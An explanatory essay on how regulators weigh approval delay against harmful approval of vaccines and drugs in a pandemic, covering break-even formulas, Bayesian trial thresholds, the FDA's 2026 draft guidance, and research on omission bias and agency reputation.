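# Approval delay versus harmful approval in a pandemic, and what changes when the designer may be untrustworthy

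## What regulators decide, and the two ways they can be wrong

In most countries a company may not sell a new drug or vaccine until a government agency has examined the evidence and agreed that the product is safe and that it works. In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress required proof of safety in 1938 and added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that European regulators had allowed onto the market, caused severe birth defects in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Under such a system the agency makes one judgement for everybody. *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (Grabowski, 1976) sets out the usual justification, which is that patients and their doctors know too little about a new drug to judge it, and manufacturers have too little reason to inform them.

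A pandemic strains that arrangement. Suppose a candidate vaccine has promising early results and the disease is killing several thousand people a day. The regulator can approve the vaccine, refuse it, or wait for more evidence. Any of these may lead to more deaths, and the regulator has to choose before knowing which one will. The same choice comes up with any countermeasure, meaning a vaccine, drug or other medical product for use against an outbreak or a biological attack.

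### What the evidence consists of

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained* describes three phases of testing a vaccine in people. In phase 1, a small number of generally healthy volunteers receive increasing doses, mainly to test safety but also to get early information on whether the vaccine provokes an immune response. In phase 2, researchers randomly assign hundreds of people of varying health and backgrounds to the vaccine or a comparison group. This phase shows the common short-term side effects and how the immune response changes with the dose, and it may provide early evidence of whether the vaccine protects people. Phase 3 is the proper test of protection. Thousands of people (tens of thousands for the COVID-19 vaccines) receive either the vaccine or a control such as a placebo, and researchers compare how many in each group fall ill.

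Even a large phase 3 trial leaves some risks unknown. If a side effect strikes one recipient in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only about an 18% chance of including at least one case, yet the same side effect would harm roughly a thousand of the first hundred million people vaccinated. A trial also can't reveal harms that take longer to appear than its follow-up period. The regulator can always get more evidence by waiting longer, but at some point has to decide without it.

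In an emergency, US law lets the FDA permit the use of an unlicensed product on less evidence than full approval needs. This permission is called an emergency use authorization. The basic standard requires only that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative, that the product "may be effective", and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. For COVID-19 vaccines the FDA asked for much more, including at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, according to the explainer *Why were the COVID-19 vaccines authorized on an emergency basis*. A manufacturer could apply using an interim analysis, a look at the data before the trial's planned end, if the results had already met a success criterion fixed in advance. At least half of the vaccine recipients in the trial had to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. The FDA also wanted well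 over 3,000 recipients whom researchers had followed for at least a month for serious adverse events.

Full approval of a vaccine, which the FDA calls licensure, rests on more of the same kind of evidence as an emergency use authorization. According to Norton Healthcare's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) Fact Sheets*, it requires at least six months of follow-up and a finding that the manufacturer can produce the vaccine safely and reliably. An authorization lasts only as long as the emergency behind it, according to Yale Medicine's *What Does EUA Mean*, and while it lasts the FDA expects the manufacturer to continue its trials and seek full approval. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine received full approval on 23 August 2021. By then, a pharmacist explained in PBS's *What does full FDA approval of a vaccine do*, the FDA had more data to review.

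Regulators have more options than yes or no. Emergency authorization is a compromise between approving a product and waiting, because people can get it now while evidence is still being collected.

### False approval, false refusal and delay

Whatever route a product takes, there are two ways for the final decision to be wrong.

| | The product is good | The product is harmful or useless |
|---|---|---|
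| The regulator approves it | Correct approval | False approval (usually "type I error") |
| The regulator refuses it | False refusal (usually "type II error") | Correct refusal |

False approval covers two different cases. A useless vaccine injures nobody directly, though people who trust it may take risks they would otherwise have avoided, and it may displace something better. A harmful vaccine injures people who were well when they received it, possibly in very large numbers. Writers often treat the two as one. Chaudhuri and Lo, for instance, describe false approval as approving an ineffective therapy that may also have dangerous side effects.

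The labels "type I" and "type II" come from statistics, where a type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true. Drug trials conventionally start from the assumption that the product does nothing, so approving an ineffective product is a type I error. Most scholars, including Carpenter and Ting (2007) in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, and most critics of the FDA use the labels this way. But some writers reverse them. Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, calls rejecting or delaying a safe and effective drug a type I error and approving a dangerous one a type II error, which would be natural if the starting assumption were that the drug is good. The statement that the FDA "minimises type I error" can therefore have opposite meanings, and readers need to check which usage a writer follows. The terms "false approval" and "false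 refusal" avoid this ambiguity.

The table records only final decisions, so it leaves out delay. An agency that approved every good product and refused every bad one would have a perfect score even if each decision took ten years. In *Deadly Overcaution*, Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked how many people died yesterday waiting for a newly approved drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. By "yesterday" he meant the two to three years that the FDA then generally spent on an application.

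The delay cost of a decision is the number of deaths that a good product would have averted had it been available earlier. In the simplest case, it is the number of lives the product saves per year multiplied by the years of delay. In Williams's example, doctors in Europe were widely using beta blockers, a class of heart drug, to prevent second heart attacks by the mid-1970s, while the FDA held back approvals because the drugs had caused cancer in animals. When the agency first approved a beta blocker for this use, in 1981, it announced that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Over about six years, that comes to Williams's figure of about 100,000 deaths, which is an upper limit because 17,000 was the most lives the agency said the drug might save in a year.

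Some critics count delay as a kind of false refusal. Cohrssen and Miller (2016), in *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, define a type II error as a decision that "delays or prevents" the approval of a beneficial product. This is partly reasonable, since people die waiting for a good product just as they die when it is refused. But it blurs a real difference. A false refusal is a mistake about the product, whereas checking delays every good product, even when the regulator checks perfectly and reaches the right answer. That delay gives the regulator a chance to catch a bad product before millions of people have taken it.

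Delaying a vaccine also does harm beyond deaths from the disease. The economist Casey Mulligan has argued that people who cannot get a vaccine turn to substitutes, such as closing schools or cancelling medical appointments, which nobody has to prove safe or effective first. *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on Mulligan's paper, adds that waiting is less harmful where the substitutes work.

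### Why critics think regulators wait too long

The complaint that the FDA is too cautious is at least half a century old. *Trends* (1973), a July column in the libertarian magazine Reason, cited a Newsweek article by Milton Friedman from that January and a 1972 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which concluded that the 1962 law did consumers more harm than good. Economists still supply much of the argument. *Quotations*, a web page that collects economists' published judgments on the FDA, lists Friedman, Peltzman, Gary Becker and Kip Viscusi among the supporters of substantial loosening, and only three economists on the other side. The compilers are critics of the agency and concede that the list is incomplete.

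The dispute also continues in Washington. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) repeats the group's earlier finding that when the FDA and its scientific advisers disagree over a drug, the FDA is far more likely to deny it than approve it. The finding doesn't show how many of those denials were mistakes. The agency's most recent attempt to require less evidence has run into trouble. Commissioner Marty Makary planned to reduce the number of studies a drug needs for approval, but he has since left. Turow (2026) explains in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* that a successor could easily undo Makary's policy changes because he preferred to make them informally rather than through formal rules.

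In its standard form the critics' argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a regulator approves a harmful product, the victims are identifiable. They have names, and their doctors and families can trace the injury to the product.
2. When a regulator refuses or delays a good product, the victims are only statistical. Someone may be able to estimate how many there were, but nobody can say who they were.
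3. Congress, the press and the public punish officials for the first kind of harm and hardly ever for the second.
4. Officials, like other people, take some account of what will happen to them.
5. Therefore officials demand more evidence, and wait longer, than they would if they gave every death the same weight.

The first two premises are about what people can see. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a standard statement of the case, illustrates them with a boy in Michigan. If a new drug kills him, television crews interview his parents and people blame the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors will probably never learn that the drug existed. Tabarrok says such people end up in an "invisible graveyard". He used the phrase in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), and in 2023 he applied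 it to vaccines as well as drugs. He wrote that longer and larger trials do increase safety, but that decisions lean towards delay because nobody sees this graveyard.

To support the third premise, critics most often quote Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner. While in office, he told the National Press Club in Washington on 29 October 1974 that he was "unable to find a single instance" in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug. He added that hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent for the agency to count. Schmidt thought his staff could only conclude that approving a controversial drug would probably lead to an investigation, while rejecting it would not. People often quote the remark with a year but no source, but Grabowski printed the passage at length two years later, with a footnote citing the speech.

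Schmidt took over the FDA in 1973, when complaints to Congress by a group of its employees were already causing a row. The Ford Library Museum records that he and his deputies went straight into hearings about the complaints. He was describing pressure he was under at the time, so he was well informed but not entirely neutral. He also disagreed with the critics when they blamed regulation for the fall in the number of new drugs since the early 1960s, replying that biomedical knowledge had reached a plateau.

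Later officials have told similar stories. Frank Young, commissioner in the 1980s, called the FDA "a slow-moving target that bleeds profusely when hit", a line that Henry Miller, a physician and former FDA official, repeats in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution*. Miller's own experience, which he recounts in an essay for the Hoover Institution, bears on the fourth premise. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin made with recombinant DNA. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday and got the next person up to sign instead. This is one man's recollection of one drug,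 but if it is accurate, only fear of blame explains the refusal, since the supervisor had no doubts about the insulin.

Many critics also argue that a false refusal does more damage than a false approval, because a false approval tends to be corrected. Patients fall ill, doctors report it, lawyers sue, and the regulator withdraws the product. The FDA relies on this to some extent. It expects a manufacturer with an emergency authorization to follow up recipients actively, and it runs several monitoring systems with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to detect problems after release. A false refusal is harder to detect this way, because a product that nobody takes produces no data. Tabarrok concludes that a regulator can approve more readily than it could if it had to choose between approval and refusal only once.

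All of this assumes that the developer wants a product that works, and that a harmful one is approved only because nobody has yet discovered the harm. An untrustworthy designer raises a separate question, because it may want its product to do harm or to fail, and may shape the product or its data so that neither the trials nor later monitoring reveals the problem in time.

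## Weighing delay against harm when the designer is honest

Suppose the developer of a new vaccine wants it to work and hands over all its data. The regulator can then be wrong about the vaccine only because the evidence is incomplete, and four numbers are enough to work out, roughly, whether to approve it now or keep testing.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the product is harmful, given the evidence so far. D is the number of deaths that a good product would avert during the wait, and H is the number that a harmful product would cause in general use. The last number, s, is the detection power of the extra testing, which is the probability that it would reveal a harm that is really there. The avoidable deaths in each case are:

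| | The product is good (probability 1 − p) | The product is harmful (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0 | H |
| Wait and test | D | 0 if testing reveals the harm, H if it doesn't |

On average, then, approving now costs p·H deaths. Waiting costs (1 − p)·D, because a good product arrives late, plus p·(1 − s)·H, because testing sometimes misses the harm. Comparing the two, waiting is better when

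p·s·H > (1 − p)·D

The left side is the expected number of deaths that further testing prevents, and the right side is the expected number that the delay causes. They are equal at the break-even probability:

p = D / (D + s·H)

A regulator who thinks harm is likelier than this should wait. Otherwise it should approve.

Suppose that 20 million people will receive the vaccine and that, if it is harmful, it will kill 1 in 10,000 of them, so H is 2,000. Further testing has an 80% chance of revealing the harm. If waiting leads to 53,000 deaths, roughly one model's estimate of the lives that earlier COVID-19 vaccination would have saved, the break-even probability is 53,000 / (53,000 + 1,600), or about 97%. The regulator would have to be almost certain that the vaccine was harmful for waiting to make sense. Even a perfect test would only lower the break-even probability to 96%, because the delay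 would lead to far more deaths than the vaccine could cause.

If waiting causes only 500 deaths, because the disease is spreading slowly or the extra test is quick, the break-even probability falls to 500 / (500 + 1,600), or about 24%, even though the vaccine is the same. So two people who agree on how dangerous the vaccine might be can still disagree about whether to wait if they disagree about D.

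### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that testing never leads the regulator to reject a good vaccine. In practice, a good vaccine may fail a test because a few recipients happened to fall ill. The deaths it would have prevented after the wait then add to those during the wait. If there is a 1% chance of this and the vaccine would have gone on to save 50,000 people, waiting leads to another 500 expected deaths, and the break-even probability in the second example rises from 24% to 38%.

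The formula also treats waiting as a single block of time, with approval at the end if the product passes. A regulator can usually choose how long to wait, and later months of testing tend to reveal less than earlier ones. Suppose the 500 deaths fall evenly over two months, and testing has a 60% chance of revealing a harm in the first month and an 80% chance by the end of the second. If the regulator thinks the vaccine is 30% likely to be harmful, approving at once leads to 600 expected deaths, waiting two months leads to 470, and waiting only one month leads to 415. The regulator should compare the deaths another month of waiting would cause with the deaths that month's extra evidence would prevent.

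H has to be a net figure, the deaths that the product causes minus any that it prevents. In the first example, a vaccine that killed 1 in 10,000 recipients but otherwise worked would save far more people than it killed, so it should not count as harmful.

A useless but harmless product is an awkward case. With H at zero, the formula never favours waiting, even though approving such a product can cost lives indirectly. To include this, let u be the probability that the product is useless, W the deaths that follow from approving a useless product, and t the probability that testing would expose it. Waiting is then better when

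p·s·H + u·t·W > (1 − p − u)·D

Suppose the vaccine in the second example, with D at 500, has a 5% chance of being harmful and a 25% chance of being useless. If W is 2,000 and t is 80%, the useless case adds 400 expected deaths to the left side and the harmful case adds only 80. The total exceeds the 350 on the right, so the regulator should wait, mainly to find out whether the vaccine works at all. If W is 1,000, the regulator should approve. W depends heavily on the alternatives. It is small when there are none, and could be large when a better vaccine is a few weeks away and people who have had the first one don't bother to get it.

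### What a clean trial can exclude

The regulator has some evidence about H. By the time it considers a vaccine, a large trial has usually finished or is well under way, and if a side effect hasn't appeared in that trial, that limits how common it can be.

If none of n people has had a side effect, the 95% upper bound on its risk is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true risk is r, the probability that none of the n people has the side effect is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) and falls to 5% when rn is about 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators require drug-safety staff to use the rule, and dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

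For a trial arm of 20,000 people with no cases, the bound is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. Among 20 million recipients, that would be at most 3,000 cases. A trial could miss the fatal side effect in the examples above, which affects 1 in 10,000 people, because an arm of that size would have a 13.5% chance of containing no cases. A much more common side effect would almost certainly have appeared. If H is 3,000 instead of 2,000, the break-even probability in the first example is still about 96%.

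A clean trial also lowers p. Suppose a very pessimistic regulator initially sees a 50% chance that the vaccine kills 1 in 10,000 recipients. If the trial gives it to 20,000 people and none die from it, that probability falls to about 12% by Bayes' theorem. This is below the 24% break-even probability in the second example, so even this regulator should approve the vaccine when waiting would lead to only 500 deaths.

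This reasoning works only if researchers would recognise a case when they saw one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask, before accepting a report of no adverse events, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Some people in any group of 20,000 will die within a few months for unrelated reasons, so one death among the vaccinated proves little unless it is of an unusual kind. How easily researchers can recognise a case also affects s. If a single case were enough to expose a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 recipients, following another 16,000 recipients would give the 80% detection power in the examples. If researchers needed several cases to be confident, they would have to follow many more recipients.

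The bound is also much weaker for subgroups. If 2,000 of the 20,000 recipients were over 75, the trial can rule out only risks above about 1 in 670 for that age group.

People can mistake a bound for an estimate. Regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to certain side effects that nobody saw until the product was on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people had the side effect, the rule gives 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million.

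### Choosing the threshold for approval

The break-even formula takes the trial as given and compares approving with waiting. A fuller analysis would also determine the trial's size and how strong the evidence of benefit must be. Researchers customarily design drug trials so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing (the significance threshold) and an effective one has about an 80% chance (the trial's power). Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call both numbers arbitrary. They note that drug researchers adopted them from other industries, chiefly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less damage than rejecting an effective drug for a fatal disease.

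Their alternative is Bayesian decision analysis, which chooses the trial size and threshold that minimise expected harm, given prior probabilities and the harm each error does. The proposal to minimise a weighted average of the two errors goes back to the statisticians Savage and Lindley, whose work on it began in the early 1960s (Grieve, 2024, *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*). Montazerhodjat and Lo added a way to get the weights from public health data.

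They consider a trial with n patients taking the drug and n taking a placebo or the existing treatment. Either the drug does nothing for the disease and has side effects, or it improves the measured outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation. They give each possibility a prior probability of one half. They admit that the first is a worst case, since an ineffective drug need not have side effects, and their model excludes drugs that are ineffective but harmless.

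Four costs enter the calculation. N is the number of patients with the disease, c₁ the harm to one person of taking the ineffective drug, and c₂ the harm to one person of going without the effective one. If α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails, the expected cost is proportional to

N·c₁·α + N·c₂·β + n·c₁ + n·γ·N·c₂

The first two terms measure the harm from a wrong decision after the trial. The third measures the harm to the n trial patients who take an ineffective drug. The last measures the harm from delay, since each extra patient in the trial makes everyone else wait a little longer for a drug that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per arm is 4% as harmful as never approving the drug. They chose this value rather than estimating it from data.

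For a trial of a given size, the regulator should approve the drug if the probability that it is ineffective, given the results, is below c₂ / (c₁ + c₂). This is the break-even formula with c₂ in place of D and c₁ in place of s·H, where s is 1 because refusing a drug prevents all of its side effects.

To put numbers on c₁ and c₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo used a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. They measured the severity of a disease by adding its deaths to the years that patients lived with disability (weighted by how disabling the condition was) and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gives a figure between 0 and 1. They applied the same method to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07, and used that as c₁ for every drug. The thresholds that came out vary widely:

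| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Optimal threshold | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Pneumococcal pneumonia | 0.30 | 9.5% | 1,550 |
| Influenza | 0.20 | 6.0% | 1,744 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Customary trial with 80% power | | 2.5% | 1,005 |

For pancreatic cancer the break-even probability is 0.71 / (0.07 + 0.71), or 91%. So the regulator should approve a drug even if, after the trial, it is 90% likely not to work, because the patients have so little to lose. For prostate cancer the figure is 42%.

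Critics of the FDA usually cite the pancreatic cancer result, but the same analysis finds the customary standard too lax for 5 of the 25 diseases: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. These five diseases account for about three quarters of all the cases in the study, counting a person with two diseases twice. The analysis also doesn't support shorter trials for every disease. The optimal pancreatic cancer trial is about as large as a customary one with 80% power, and the optimal prostate cancer trial is more than twice as large. For the deadliest diseases, the biggest change is in how readily the regulator approves a drug once the results are in.

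Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate that the customary standard, a 2.5% threshold with 80% power, is optimal only if approving an ineffective drug is about five times as bad as refusing an effective one. That ratio corresponds to a disease severity of about 0.01 on their scale. For comparison, mild anaemia has a disability weight of 0.005.

The results changed little in a later version of the analysis. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

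### How far to trust the thresholds

The optimal thresholds are very sensitive to the assumptions. If the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, Montazerhodjat and Lo's optimal threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. With a prior of 40%, their formulas give a threshold of roughly 17%.

The harm assigned to side effects matters about as much. A single figure can't be right for all drugs, since a toxic chemotherapy does far more harm than a mild tablet, and Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest replacing it with data from earlier phases of testing. Doubling the figure for pancreatic cancer cuts the optimal threshold to about 13%. A regulator judging a new kind of vaccine has a harder problem, because nobody has yet seen the side effects that would matter most.

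I find one assumption hard to defend.

 

Montazerhodjat and Lo count the entire burden of the disease as the harm of refusing an effective drug, as though the drug would have removed all of it. But the drug in their model has a small effect, improving the outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed a tenth of the burden, the same formulas would give an optimal threshold of about 3.5%, not far from the customary 2.5%. With this correction, the threshold should still rise with the severity of the disease, but the claim that 2.5% is ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer may not hold.

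Tabarrok objects from the other direction. In his FEE essay he welcomed the paper but argued that it understates the harm of caution because it treats the supply of candidate drugs as fixed. Larger trials cost more, so companies develop fewer drugs, and patients miss out on drugs that are never tested. This is a fair point, but an easier standard would also make it worthwhile to submit weaker candidates. That would lower the prior probability that a drug works and so call for a stricter threshold.

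The comparison with 2.5% may also exaggerate how rigid the FDA is. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the agency already accepts a greater risk of failure in drugs for seriously ill patients who have run out of options, but it decides case by case and has trouble explaining the differences.

In an epidemic, the harm from delay depends on how fast the disease is spreading. *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti Infective Therapeutics During Epidemic Outbreaks* (Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues, 2020) adds this to the method. The more infectious and deadly the epidemic, the smaller the optimal trial and the higher the optimal threshold. If each person with COVID-19 infects two others throughout the outbreak, the threshold is 7.1% for a drug and 13.6% for a vaccine. If that number starts at three and falls to 1.5, the thresholds are 14.4% and 26.4%. A regulator would have to choose between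 these thresholds early in an outbreak, when estimates of the spread are least reliable.

### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

In January 2026 the FDA published a draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, that would let companies use some of this reasoning in their applications. It applies to trials in which researchers combine new data with a prior distribution, a summary of what they knew beforehand. The draft is not binding, and it covers vaccines as well as drugs.

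Under the draft, a company would usually count a trial as a success if the probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum is high enough. The company and the FDA can set the required probability in several ways. They can choose it so that an ineffective drug has only a 2.5% chance of passing, which is how most Bayesian trials at the FDA have worked so far, according to the statistical firm Berry Consultants. They can also read the probability directly as the chance that the drug works, and decide whether the remaining chance that it doesn't, say 2%, is small enough for the disease in question.

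The customary 2.5% threshold is the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial. The chance that a drug which has passed is ineffective also depends on the share of candidates that work. If half of them work and trials have 80% power, about 3% of the drugs that pass are ineffective. If only one in ten works, the figure is 22% with the same threshold and power.

The draft also includes the approach Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed. A company may set its criterion to minimise expected loss, counting the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of refusing an effective one. It would also take account of safety, the seriousness of the disease and the other treatments available. The FDA gives no figures for these losses, so each company would have to agree them with the agency.

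The FDA no longer insists on the customary error rate when a trial draws on substantial prior information. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this a major break with the past in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (JAMA, March 2026). They support the change but see a danger that companies will choose a favourable prior. In the FDA's own example, if researchers applied adult trial results to children at full weight, the adult data alone would often meet the usual criteria for success before any child had enrolled. The FDA therefore expects companies to give such data less weight, to fix the prior in advance and to justify it. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, considers this need for justification the main message for companies.

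Evans, Fleming, Janes and Dodd, also writing in JAMA, are warier. They warn that Bayesian methods can lose some of the benefits of randomisation, allow priors that favour the company and rest on assumptions that nobody can check. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, rejects the point about randomisation but accepts that a bad prior can produce a bad answer. He recommends publishing the prior and showing the results without it. One reader replied that the real problem was a conflict of interest, and that the regulator should choose the prior. Gelman thought a company could choose the prior if it had to justify the choice, as it already does for other parts of a trial's design.

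It is unclear how widely the FDA means companies to use these Bayesian methods. In its announcement, the agency singled out rare diseases and children, where patients are few. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that drugmakers have asked the agency to say explicitly that other products qualify. There is a precedent for using the methods in an outbreak, since FDA statisticians helped design a Bayesian trial of Ebola treatments in West Africa (FDA, *Impact Story*).

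The draft covers how companies design and analyse trials, not how the FDA makes its own decisions. Gelman and colleagues think the agency should use the same methods for those decisions. Their example is Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, which the FDA refused to review in February 2026 because the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults. The agency reversed itself a week later. Gelman and colleagues argue that researchers could have weighed the risks and benefits for older adults without a new trial, by combining the existing data with results from other influenza vaccine trials.

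In a pandemic, borrowing evidence in this way could shorten the wait and so reduce D. It would help less with judging safety, because earlier trials may show that a type of vaccine tends to work, but a smaller new trial gives researchers fewer recipients in whom to notice a new side effect. By the rule of three, if no one in a vaccine arm of 20,000 people has a given side effect, the trial still can't rule out a risk of about 1 in 6,700. With 10,000 people, it can't rule out a risk of about 1 in 3,300. The FDA asks companies that borrow evidence to show that the new trial will still collect enough data to judge safety.

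## Studies of whether regulators fear visible harm too much

The break-even formula treats a death from a vaccine and a death from waiting for one as equally bad. Critics of the FDA say its officials don't weigh them equally. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people weigh the two kinds of death differently, and economists and political scientists have looked for signs of excessive caution in the FDA's record.

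### Omission bias in vaccination experiments

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic in which an unvaccinated child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

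A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below the flu's 10 in 10,000. *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) reports that most subjects set their limit well below 9, so they would have refused some vaccines that made their child safer. These reluctant subjects set an average limit of about 5, which is equivalent to treating a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from flu. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that some subjects would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. Subjects were also reluctant when they decided as a policy-maker for large numbers of children.

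Variations on the scenario suggest that people were objecting partly to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. The bias shrank sharply when subjects learned that the children whom the vaccine killed would have died of flu anyway. In another experiment, people tolerated less risk from the vaccine if the person deciding would find out how the choice had turned out. This fits the critics' premise that visible harm weighs more heavily.

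Other psychologists doubt that the bias is general. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the earlier questions were confusing and could make people look more hostile to vaccines than they were. They tested 103 students and 192 other adults. When the vaccine and the disease carried balanced risks, a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. People's choices seemed to depend on which bad outcome they expected to regret more, and for some that was the outcome of not vaccinating.

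Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that again showed the bias, though some subjects leaned towards action instead. They argued that the bias matters even if only a substantial minority of people have it. This is a good argument about vaccination rates, because every parent who refuses lowers them. It is less persuasive about a regulator, where a few senior people make the decision and may not belong to that minority.

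There is better evidence about how people judge others. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told subjects about a tennis player who wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent chooses it. Ten of 33 subjects thought the recommendation was worse, and the other 23 saw no difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one version of a story. Those who read about active harm rated it as more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation.

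Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, did not find the effect in perception or memory. The 202 women in their study rated a child's symptoms as equally severe, and remembered them equally well, whether a vaccine or a disease had caused them.

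People's answers to hypothetical questions have some connection with their behaviour. *Nudging Immunity* summarises a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman, which found that adults whose answers showed more omission bias were less likely to take up a free flu vaccination.

None of these experiments tested drug regulators, and the nearest substitute is role-play. In an internet sample of 2,399 people who read about a vaccine for a deadly flu, 48% of those imagining themselves as patients chose the vaccine, as did 57% of those deciding as parents, 63% of those writing guidelines as a medical director and 73% of those advising a patient as a physician. Responsibility for others seems to have made people less reluctant to act, which is the opposite of what the critics would expect, though participants playing a medical director didn't risk real consequences such as a congressional hearing.

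Even an official who doesn't have this bias, and weighs every death equally, has a reason to wait if the public blames people more for acting than for failing to act. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban argue that people choose omissions because they expect others to judge them less harshly. In their experiments, people who could take money from a stranger were more likely to do it by omission when a third person could punish them. Their explanation is close to the critics' argument about the FDA.

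### Reputation as an alternative explanation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, offers a different account in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA protects its reputation, meaning the beliefs about its competence and purpose held by audiences such as Congress, doctors, scientists, drug companies and patients' groups. Much of that reputation dates from thalidomide, which an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve for sale in the United States. She and the agency became famous for the refusal when it became known that the drug caused birth defects.

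On this account, approval is risky because it is hard to reverse. If the FDA later withdraws a drug, it draws attention to its mistake, whereas an agency that waits can still approve the drug later. The critics agree with that much, but waiting can also damage an agency's reputation if patients, doctors or journalists notice and complain. This implies that how long the agency waits depends on which of these groups are paying attention.

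Carpenter tested this in a 2002 paper on about 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease received more press coverage and when a wealthy organisation represented its patients. If officials worried only about the victims of bad drugs, neither should have mattered. AIDS activists, for example, protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency gave patients earlier access to experimental drugs. Critics of the FDA accept that AIDS was different, but *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* treats it as a rare exception.

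The 2002 result may have another explanation. Diseases that attract press coverage and donations may also be the ones for which a new drug is most valuable, and a regulator who cared only about health would hurry those drugs too. Carpenter tried to adjust for such differences statistically, but it isn't clear from the data how well he succeeded. If he is right, patients with obscure diseases and no organisation to represent them would wait longest.

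The two accounts differ most in a pandemic. Fear of blame for side effects should make officials slow to approve treatments for any disease, and perhaps slower to approve vaccines, because the people who receive them are healthy. Concern for reputation should make officials much faster than usual, because the whole country is waiting and newspapers print the death toll every day.

Carpenter's account also casts doubt on the claim that false approvals correct themselves. He describes the FDA staff who monitor drugs after release as weaker than the office that approved the drugs. That office has a reputation to defend, so even an agency that takes a long time to approve a drug may be slow to admit that the approval was wrong.

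### What happened after the 1962 law

Economists have mostly studied the results of regulation rather than regulators' motives. If the FDA asks for too much evidence, useful drugs should arrive late or not at all. Researchers can look for these delays and gaps by comparing the United States before and after a change in the law, or by comparing it with another country.

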